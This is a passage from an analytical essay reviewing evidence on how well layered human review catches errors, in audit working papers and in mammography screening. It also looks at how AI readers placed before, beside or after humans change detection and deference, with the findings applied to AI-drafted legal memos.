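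These figures are for one reviewer facing all the planted errors, so a second reviewer's catch rate would probably be lower.

It is hard to tell whether real reviewers do better than participants in experiments. In an experiment, the client is fictional and missed errors harm nobody. Real reviewers often know the client and can question the preparer. But they also have far more pages to read and, unlike participants, haven't been told that their reviewing is being studied.

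In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors reviewed a test for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owes but has left out of its accounts. The researchers had planted three errors in the test. The preparer had swapped the details of some invoices, failed to spread one expense over two periods, and left out of the sample a payment large enough to require testing. Seniors with more audit experience found more of the errors, as did those who had reviewed more working papers. However, seniors who had reviewed this particular test before found fewer (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that these seniors may have been overconfident, but the result could also be due to chance, because the three measures of experience overlapped a good deal.

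Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005), in *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, did find that auditors were too confident in their judgements about errors in working papers. Junior staff and seniors were equally overconfident, whatever the type of error. A firm should therefore be wary of using a reviewer's confidence to decide which outputs get a second check.

### Should each rank look for different errors?

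Audit researchers distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a miscopied number, from conceptual errors, such as choosing the wrong test or misreading its result. Gold and colleagues report that managers find more conceptual errors than seniors do, but fewer mechanical ones. Seniors differ from junior staff in the same way.

This kind of difference should make a second reviewer useful, but it has to be large to matter much. Suppose half the errors are mechanical and half conceptual, and each of two seniors finds 60% of the mechanical errors and 40% of the conceptual ones. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, 26% of the errors get past both seniors. Replacing one senior with a manager who has the opposite strengths only reduces this to 24%. If the rates were 80% and 20%, the same replacement would reduce the share from 34% to 16%.

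Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested whether seniors and managers complement each other. When they pooled the errors that seniors and managers had found separately, each rank added errors that the other had missed, but only when the auditors worked in the industry they specialised in. Outside that industry, they were not effective at finding errors.

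Within their own industry, real teams found as many conceptual errors as the pooled individuals but fewer mechanical ones. Outside it, they found fewer of both. So two people working in sequence miss some errors that they could find separately. Perhaps managers assume that the senior has already checked the arithmetic, which would be a form of loafing.

Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, asked 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm to review hypothetical working papers. Reviewers who looked for only one type of error took longer on average and had a higher error rate than those who looked for everything. This result goes against professional guidance from around 2000, which recommended that each rank check only for the errors it is good at finding. The guidance was partly meant to save time, since audit managers were spending more than half their working hours on review.

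This result counts against the earlier suggestion, based only on arithmetic, that one lawyer should check the memo's citations and another should search for missing judgments. The arithmetic assumes that reviewers get no worse at their own part when they stop doing the rest. But the two parts may depend on each other. A lawyer who finds that a citation barely supports the point has learned something about the argument, but may not pursue it if told to check only the citations. Bamber and Ramsay studied one firm, so their result doesn't rule out dividing the work. Still, it would be safer to choose reviewers with different strengths and have both read the whole memo.

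### Does it help to know the preparer?

In *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996), reviewers sometimes did better when they knew and trusted the preparer, even though anchoring and loafing would both be expected to make them do worse.

The experiment included two types of error. A classification error is a mistake about a single item in the sample, for example marking an invoice as correct when it isn't. A conclusion error is a wrong inference from the sample to the whole set of accounts it came from. Reviewers who didn't know the preparer repeated more of the preparer's work than reviewers who did, but they found no more classification errors. Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one.

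The extra work done by reviewers who didn't know the preparer seems to have been wasted, much as the students in the circuit-board experiment looked at most of each picture but still missed some defects. Familiarity may have helped on the complex task because reviewers knew how the preparer reasons and where that reasoning tends to go wrong. If so, a lawyer who has reviewed a hundred memos from the same AI system might have a similar advantage, at least until the firm switches to a new version. This is speculation, since knowing a colleague may be quite different from knowing a piece of software.

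### When reviewers try to discount a bias

Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman (2015) found that audit reviewers gave a preparer's conclusion more weight when they knew the preparer was biased, although they should have given it less. Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases* describes their online experiment with 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. The participants averaged more than nine years of experience.

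Each participant reviewed a judgement about the inventory of a company that made electronic components. A competitor had developed a prototype that might be better and would probably cost about 20% less, so the inventory might be worth less than the company's accounts showed. The preparer had recommended either keeping the recorded value or reducing it by $1.2 million.

The researchers told only some participants how the preparer felt about the client's controller, the executive in charge of its accounts. In the version with no write-down, the preparer had worked with the controller at another company and really liked him. In the version with the large write-down, the preparer had found him arrogant and extremely unpleasant. The table shows the reviewers' average proposed write-down.

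| Preparer's recommendation | Reviewers who knew nothing of the preparer's feelings | Reviewers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

The recommendation did not significantly influence reviewers who knew nothing of the preparer's feelings. The two recommendations were $1.2 million apart, but these reviewers' averages differed by only about $64,000, or 5% of that gap. Reviewers who knew about the preparer's feelings had good reason to distrust the recommendation, yet they moved closer to it, with averages that differed by about $315,000, or 26% of the gap.

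They probably knew about the risk. In a supplementary experiment, 38 of 40 experienced auditors said there was at least some chance that a preparer's feelings would distort the judgement, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman explain the result as an "ironic rebound effect". To ignore information, people have to keep checking whether they are using it, which keeps it in mind. The effect should be stronger when people, like these reviewers, don't know how much to discount the information. Psychologists have found something similar in jurors told to disregard evidence.

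The experiment did not establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Frank and Hoffman suggest that in real audits reviewers may also pick up the preparer's liking or dislike of the client. Another possibility is that some participants treated the controller's personality as evidence about the accounts. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the client's staff as competent and setting the earlier relationship at a different company, but a reviewer might still trust an unpleasant controller's figures less.

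The reviewers in the table who knew nothing of the preparer's feelings resisted the recommendation well, which suggests that a finished judgement need not sway an experienced reviewer who also has the evidence. The other reviewers' results suggest that a warning about bias can do harm if it doesn't tell reviewers how to correct for it. A firm that tells its lawyers "this AI system tends to favour the client's position" may be giving them such a warning. Hoffman recommends that reviewers ask what judgement the preparer would probably have reached from the evidence in the working papers. This gives reviewers a specific task, but the experiment did not test it.

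### Do partners follow their staff?

By the time a file reaches the partner, three people may already have agreed on a conclusion. *The Effect of "Team" Versus "Group" Audit Format Characteristics on Risk Assessments* (Kent, Arnold and Schmee, 2003) studied how much that agreement affects the partner. Its 31 groups came from 30 small American firms, and each group had a partner, a manager, a senior and a junior who had worked together before.

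One or two days before the groups met, each person read three cases and wrote down how confident, from 0 to 100%, they would need to be in a client's claim before signing off without further work. In 16 of the groups, the junior then wrote their answer and a short reason on a sheet of paper. The senior read it and added an answer, then the manager and the partner did the same. Everyone could revise their original answer. The other 15 groups discussed each case until they agreed on a single figure.

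The partners mostly kept to their own first view. In the written chain, a partner's final answer differed by an average of 4.1 points from the partner's own first answer and 16.1 points from the answers the other three had written on the sheet. When the groups discussed the cases, the agreed answer differed by 5.3 points from the partner's first answer and 12.3 points from the other members' first answers. Kent and colleagues conclude that staff influence partners more in discussion than in writing.

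The evidence for that difference is weak. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.044), and the two figures for the other members aren't fully comparable, because the written groups' figure includes answers that seniors and managers had already had a chance to revise. The formats also differed in more than talking versus writing, because only the groups that talked had to reach agreement.

The partners' independence eases the worry that they just sign what their staff send up. But each partner had recorded an answer first, as in the remedy for anchoring discussed earlier, and then read only a few lines of reasoning from each colleague. A partner who first sees a case in a long, well-argued file may be much easier to persuade. The cases also had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the partners were right to keep their original answers.

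### The reviewer from outside the team

An engagement quality reviewer should be harder to sway because they did not work on the audit. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required a new American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to make a second partner's approval mandatory for each audit report on a public company. According to Tax Notes' *PCAOB Announces SEC Approval of Auditing Standard*, the regulator's acting chairman said the resulting standard should make reviewers more likely to find serious deficiencies before investors see the report. The standard, now called AS 1220, applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2009.

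The PCAOB also inspects audits after the firm has issued its opinion. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) covers parts of more than 800 audits. In 39% of them, down from 46% the year before, the inspectors believed that the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 20% at the Big Four. A partner and an outside reviewer should have reviewed all of these audits, so serious weaknesses often get through several layers of review.

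Weaknesses in quality review have been among the hardest for firms to fix. When PCAOB inspectors criticise a firm's system of quality control, the firm has a year to satisfy the PCAOB that it has dealt with the criticism. In 2024, the PCAOB ruled on firms' responses to 101 inspection reports and found about a third of the responses unsatisfactory. Engagement quality review was the most common area of failure.

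Deficiency rates at the largest firms have recently improved a lot. Deloitte's fell from 14% in the 2024 inspections to 5% in the 2025 ones, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY's fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) cautions that a fall this steep in one year could mean either that the audits improved or that the inspectors became more lenient.

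Results elsewhere did not improve as much. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%. In a survey by an international group of audit regulators, the share of listed-company audits with at least one finding rose slightly again in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

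Inspectors see the weaknesses that survived review but don't count the ones that reviewers caught and corrected, so none of these percentages is a catch rate. A firm whose staff make many errors and whose reviewers catch most of them could have the same deficiency rate as a firm with careful staff and reviewers who catch nothing.

The audits that inspectors choose may also be unusual. Of the brokerage audits it inspected for its *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2025), the PCAOB selected 94% because of their risks and 6% at random. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can fail to test a figure that happens to be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' own trade body, makes this point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*.

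Audits look much better when judged by the accounts themselves. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) looked at how often American public companies have had to correct serious misstatements in their published accounts. Since 2007 the rate has been low compared with the 5% that auditors commonly treat as acceptable. They also interviewed 20 members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor, and 19 said that audit quality in the market was strong.

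But this measure includes only the misstatements that somebody later discovered. It also counts accounts that were sound from the start as audit successes. If 97% of companies would have published sound accounts without any audit, audits that caught nothing would still have a misstatement rate of only 3%. Similarly, a mammogram reader who cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time.

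*Audit Engagement Review* uses mistakes in the published audit report as a more direct sign of poor review. Several senior people should have read this short document, so a visible mistake suggests that they did not read it carefully. Such mistakes were more common when the auditors were short of time and less common for important clients. They were also associated with misstatements in the accounts that companies later corrected. The measure is crude, but any organisation could easily copy it, for example by counting wrong names and dates in memos that two lawyers have approved.

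### Why enforcement cases give no catch rate

Regulators sometimes punish individual quality reviewers, and the published cases give more detail about what went wrong than inspection statistics do. *An Analysis of SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Against Engagement Quality Reviewers* (Kozloski, Messier and Kochetova-Kozloski, 2010) found 28 cases since 1993 in which the PCAOB or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sanctioned a reviewer. Only eight involved the largest firms. In 23 cases, the regulator accused the reviewer of lacking due professional care. Nearly all of these 23 reviewers had not been sceptical enough, and 20 had relied too much on what the company's management told them.

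Management's explanations can reach the quality reviewer through the audit team's file, where the team has already presented them as support for its conclusion. These cases therefore fit the idea that a finished document persuades its reader, but they are weak evidence for it, because a regulator looking back at a failed audit can nearly always say that the reviewer should have been more sceptical.

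The 28 cases can't show the catch rate either, because they include only flawed audits that a reviewer approved, someone later discovered, and a regulator decided to pursue. When a reviewer catches a flawed audit, the team does more work and the public never hears of it. The same 28 cases could have occurred whether reviewers caught nine in ten flawed audits or one in ten.

The PCAOB (2015) announced settlements with seven firms over quality review and other violations, five of which had let clients use their audit reports without a quality review. In a 2025 case, the PCAOB sanctioned a firm over 17 audits that were reviewed, but by a senior manager who reported to the partner in charge. That partner also evaluated the manager's performance and set the manager's pay, so the manager had strong reasons not to disagree.

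Other cases do concern a reviewer's judgement. *SEC Issues Settled Order Against Audit Partner* (2023), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a partner who reviewed four consecutive annual audits of one company and, the SEC alleged, did not properly evaluate the team's significant judgements in any of them. The partner settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

The number of enforcement cases also changes with policy. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC and the PCAOB together began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, after both got new leaders with different views on enforcement. Better review is unlikely to explain a drop of about a third in one year.

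### Does review also make people more careful?

Experiments with planted errors may understate what review achieves, because every reviewer gets the same file. In a real firm, preparers know someone will read their work. Gold and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors did better work when they expected a review.

Suppose a preparer would make 40 errors without a review but makes only 30 when expecting one, and the reviewer finds half of those. The review has then prevented 10 errors and removed 15, or about 63% of the original 40. An experiment with planted errors would measure only the reviewer's 50% detection rate.

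This is the opposite of Sagan's worry that people take more risks when they have a backup. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on whether the reviewer's findings affect how the preparer is judged. An audit senior's questions go back to the person who prepared the file and may affect that person's evaluation, much like the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the Berlin experiments. With an AI-drafted memo, this benefit would presumably come from the junior lawyer, who may check the draft more carefully when a senior lawyer will read it. We can't assume that the AI system will write a better draft for the same reason.

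Review also trains preparers. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, two former auditors rated how much each reviewer's comments would help the preparer develop. Reviewers wrote more helpful comments when they expected to benefit from coaching the preparer. They were more likely to expect this if the preparer would probably return the following year. Reviewers who coached more took longer but also found more of the three planted errors.

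The researchers conclude that coaching helps reviewers find errors, perhaps because they have to think harder about the work to explain it. A statistical model in which coaching leads to error detection fit their data better than one in which error detection leads to coaching. However, the raters counted comments about gaps in the evidence as coaching, so finding an error automatically gave reviewers something to coach on. The apparent benefit could therefore come largely from how the researchers measured coaching.

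Even if coaching doesn't help the reviewer find errors, it should reduce the number the preparer makes next time. Firms lose some of this benefit because their teams change often. *Coaching Today's Auditors* cites research showing that people who weren't on the same audit the year before work about half of a team's hours. A law firm could also lose the benefit if senior lawyers correct the AI system's drafts without telling the junior lawyers what they missed.

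Some errors surface only after the review, when someone opens the file for another reason. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors what they would do if they found such an error before the company published its accounts. Auditors were generally more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's. When their office treated errors as something to learn from, they were about as willing to report either, but in an office that looked for someone to blame, they were less willing to report a colleague's. These differences appeared only for mechanical errors; for conceptual errors, neither the office's attitude nor whose error it was made a clear difference.

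## What changes when one of the readers is an AI?

An AI system can take one of three positions in a review chain. It can come before the human, who sees its suggestion while judging the case. It can work beside the humans, as a separate reader whose verdict they don't see until they have given their own. Or it can come after the human, as a safety net that raises an alert only when the human has passed a case that the AI scores as suspicious. A service can also use the AI's scores to decide how many people should read each case.

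### When the AI's suggestion comes first

In the best-known experiment on the first position, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

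| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the researchers simulated the AI, and few services would buy a product that was wrong 12 times in 40. The experiment also compared readings with right suggestions to readings with wrong ones, rather than to readings without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

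*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that filled both gaps. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms on their own, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them.

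The AI's false alarms did no such damage. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers reported a suspicious area on it when they read alone, and only two did with the AI. The AI had put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

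Both results could also have occurred if the readers had just become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would have lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's influence from such a shift, though a loss of 32 percentage points seems too large for the shift alone to explain.

Eye tracking showed only a small change in how the readers searched. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixated on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. The students in the circuit-board experiment likewise kept searching but missed more defects.

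Other recent studies suggest that experience protects people better than this. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers, found that false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the false findings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation, found that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents did as well as before.

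These results may be compatible with the NHS readers' results because experience helps people judge a spot they are already looking at. An expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it. When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the expert has no mark to inspect and must keep searching an image that the software has apparently cleared. This is a guess, but if it's right, a senior lawyer would be much better at rejecting a bad argument in an AI-drafted memo than at noticing a judgment the memo left out.

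AI advice can still make readers better overall. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better with the AI, but in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On average, they gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and under time pressure they gave it more. More experienced experts relied on it less.

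### Does judging first protect the reader?

An experiment in Milan came close to testing whether judging first helps people resist wrong AI advice, and the result was discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category, then had six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, they changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

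The two rates measure slightly different things, because the first may include mammograms that the radiologist would have misjudged without any advice. Six readers is also a very small sample, and the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a real product would be. Still, the results show no sign of a large benefit from judging first. In a commentary from the same year, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless calls judging first "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. It seems to protect rather little, though, if the reader can still change the verdict and only the final one counts.

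Adding heatmaps, which show the parts of the image that drove the AI's rating, cut both error rates to about 17%. But the radiologists always read with heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Pesapane's commentary warns that a heatmap can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants interpreted an X-ray before seeing the AI's feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Based on those figures, the feedback improves accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. But a service that adds human review specifically to catch the AI's errors should give more weight to the drop in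 accuracy when the AI is wrong.

### A safety net that waits for the human

The main evidence on putting the AI after the human is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose between an ordinary viewer and one with AI support. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI viewer.

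The software scored every mammogram in advance, but the AI viewer did not show a suspicious score before the radiologist had read the images. An alert appeared only if the radiologist judged the images normal and the software's score was very high. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. If the radiologist accepted it, the case went to a consensus conference, where at least three radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

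| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 |
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

An alert therefore appeared in about one in 117 examinations, and radiologists rejected roughly half of the alerts. The 204 cancers amount to about 8 per 10,000 women, the same rate as the second human reader added in England and in the later Dutch series. The safety net led to 2.7 recalls for each of these cancers, compared with 7.5 for the Dutch second readers.

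Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women, and one flag was enough for a consensus conference. But some of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may have had cancer too, and only two or three years of follow-up can show how many.

The safety net leaves the first judgement free of the AI's influence because the radiologist searches without seeing any AI marks. But a radiologist who knows that the software will point out an oversight may search less carefully, much as Sagan feared that backups encourage people to take risks. PRAIM did not measure this directly. Detection rose overall, so if the comparison with the control group is sound, the AI added more detected cancers than any carelessness caused radiologists to miss.

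In PRAIM, radiologists also saw some of the AI's output before they opened the images, because the software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. They read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those with no prediction. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. In the control group, where they read without seeing the AI's predictions, they found 25 among 107,164 that the software had scored the same way. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36. The gap of 16 could be due to chance or to which examinations the radiologists chose to read with AI. Even if the tag caused all of it, the loss would be small compared with the 204 cancers found as a result of the software's alerts.

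### How radiologists' habits biased PRAIM

The radiologists' freedom to choose a viewer for each examination caused a serious problem. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had sensible reasons for switching. The AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function, and consensus conferences went more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

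If a radiologist did this every day, nearly all the women with cancer would end up in the control group, and the AI group would have a very low detection rate however good the AI was. The actual imbalance was milder, with 59.4% of the AI group tagged "normal" compared with 53.3% of the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behaviour bias", and they had to replace their planned analysis because of it.

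Their new analysis gave more weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. This made the groups comparable on those two factors. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of about 8%. After the adjustment they were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment also reversed the difference in recall rates. The raw rate was clearly higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but the adjusted rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 against 38.3.

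So more than half of the reported gain in detection depends on the statistical correction, as does the claim that the gain came without extra recalls. The correction seems reasonable. When the researchers applied the same method to a fake intervention that should have had no effect, it showed almost none (0.8%), though with a wide margin of error. The count of 204 cancers doesn't depend on the correction, and it would account for most of the adjusted gain of one cancer per 1,000 women. But a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

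About 60% of that adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, so the worry about overdiagnosis applies to the AI at least as much as to a second human reader.

### A reader with different blind spots

When an AI reads the same cases in parallel with humans, its verdict can be as independent as a blinded radiologist's. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this arrangement on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score, and a consensus meeting discussed every case that either radiologist or the software had flagged. Together, the radiologists and the software found 115 cancers. The software alone flagged 10 of them, and it missed 13 that a radiologist flagged.

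| Who reads | Cancers flagged | Cases for the consensus meeting | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 or 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

(The last row reaches 115 by definition, because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the three had flagged.)

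As a third reader, the AI added about 15 recalls and 86 consensus discussions for each extra cancer found. When the AI replaced the second radiologist, it and the remaining radiologist found five or six more cancers than two radiologists did, with only 15 more recalls. That looks like a better trade-off, but the difference could be due to chance.

On these small numbers, most of the AI's advantage over a second radiologist comes from its higher sensitivity, and only a cancer or two from its different mistakes. Two average radiologists missed the same 10 of the 115 cancers, while a radiologist and the AI missed the same 4 or 5. By the earlier formula, the two radiologists' misses correlate at about 0.18. If the second reader were as sensitive as the AI but its misses had that same correlation with the first radiologist's, the pair would have missed about 6. The software also flagged more women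 than the average radiologist did, which makes it easier to miss fewer cancers.

But AI and radiologists do seem to make different kinds of mistakes. Of 14 lobular cancers, which tend to distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump, the AI flagged 13 and the average radiologist flagged 7. A second radiologist is likely to struggle with the same subtle distortions, even when blinded to the first reading, but a reader that works differently might find them easy.

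All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target. The average radiologist flagged 10 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the AI flagged 8. This difference is far too small to show that radiologists are better at detecting them, but the totals could understate the harm of losing the radiologist, since missing one aggressive cancer matters more than missing several slow-growing ones.

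A much larger NHS study may well agree with the German one, even though most of the extra cancers found with AI were classed as "high risk". Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's AI system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women. Counting every cancer that appeared within 39 months, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and the first reader 43.7%. They then simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the AI. The new pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the 231 as high risk, but they count every invasive cancer as high risk, including slow-growing ones like those that only the AI flagged in Germany.

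The AI in the NHS study flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer. A flag helps only if it leads someone to the cancer, and the AI marked the exact spot in 58% of the flagged cases, or about 15% of all the interval cancers. The simulated gains also assume that arbiters would act on the AI's flags. In a Swedish study that DOTmed reports, however, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged.

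The AI used only the four current images, while human readers can also compare them with a woman's earlier ones. At first screens, when there are no earlier images, the AI recalled 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and found at least as many cancers. At later screens, it recalled more women than the human readers did. Giving a second reviewer, human or AI, different information may therefore be another way to make the two reviewers' errors less alike.

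Replacing the second reader with an AI would have cut ordinary reads by 46% but raised arbitration reads by 60%, because the AI makes different mistakes from the first reader and so disagrees with them more often. Kelly and colleagues count one arbitration read as five ordinary ones, which reduces the time saved to 32%.

They also ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, where it would have recalled 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human readers. The researchers had set its threshold using images from about 2016, and the sites had since introduced newer X-ray machines, among other changes. After they adjusted the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. Human readers change too, but thirty readers at a service won't all double their recalls in the same week. If a single AI system reads every case, one unnoticed change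 can affect all its readings at once. Here the change caused false alarms, which are easy to notice, but a change that made the AI miss more cancers could go undetected for years.

### Letting the AI decide who gets two readers

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether every mammogram needs a second human reader. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. About 90% of these examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of AI in screening.

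*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% reduction could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, but the trial only had to rule out a 20% increase, and it did. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

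Some of the gain in sensitivity may not benefit patients, because sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Healio's *Q&A* (2025) reports 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, with only 83 more recalls. From the interval cancer rates, about 82 women had interval cancers with AI and 93 without. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screen, and some may be overdiagnosis. The position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That's plausible, though overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small. More reassuringly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59),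 although the researchers didn't test that difference.

MASAI doesn't show that allocation alone produced these results. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to see while they read, so they saw its output before they reached a judgment. The marks might have accounted for most of the benefit. Radiologists who read alone may also have tried harder because no colleague would read after them, which would be consistent with the loafing experiments.

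Allocation also affects the readers, because it puts many more cancers in one group of cases and leaves very few in the other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 reader study, warns that radiologists may shift their recall threshold in response without noticing. A radiologist who knows that the AI gave a case a low score also has an extra reason to clear it. The trial shows that any resulting harm was too small to raise interval cancers much. It is also the best evidence so far that a service can drop the second human reader from most cases, provided its risk score is good enough to pick the cases that still need one.

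### What happens to the gain if people defer?

A different kind of reader helps only if both readers use their own judgement. In Lehnen and colleagues' data, the AI alone flagged 102 cancers, and an average radiologist working separately found 8 or 9 of the 13 it missed. If the radiologist had copied the AI, the pair would have found 102, fewer than two radiologists would have found.

Partial deference would also be costly. Suppose the radiologist saw the AI's marks first and lost as much sensitivity on its misses as the NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment did. The radiologist would then add about 5 cancers instead of 8 or 9, for a total of about 107. Two radiologists found 105 without any AI, so most of the advantage of having a different kind of reader would be gone. (The calculation mixes two very different studies, and it ignores cancers that the AI's marks would help the radiologist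 find.)

Deference is also hard to notice, because it looks more sensible as the AI improves. A radiologist who follows a system that is right 99% of the time will nearly always be right, and will get little practice at catching the remaining 1%. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the 2023 experiment, that people should feel accountable for their own decisions. The results of the pilots' experiment described earlier suggest that feeling accountable is not always enough.

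In the law firm, the AI writes the memo, so it comes before the human. The firm could still put a second AI system after the junior lawyer. The lawyer would read the memo and record a verdict before the software listed any passages that the lawyer had passed but it had scored as likely errors. This would copy PRAIM's safety net, but a lawyer can't check an alert about a missing court judgment as quickly as a radiologist can look at a marked spot.

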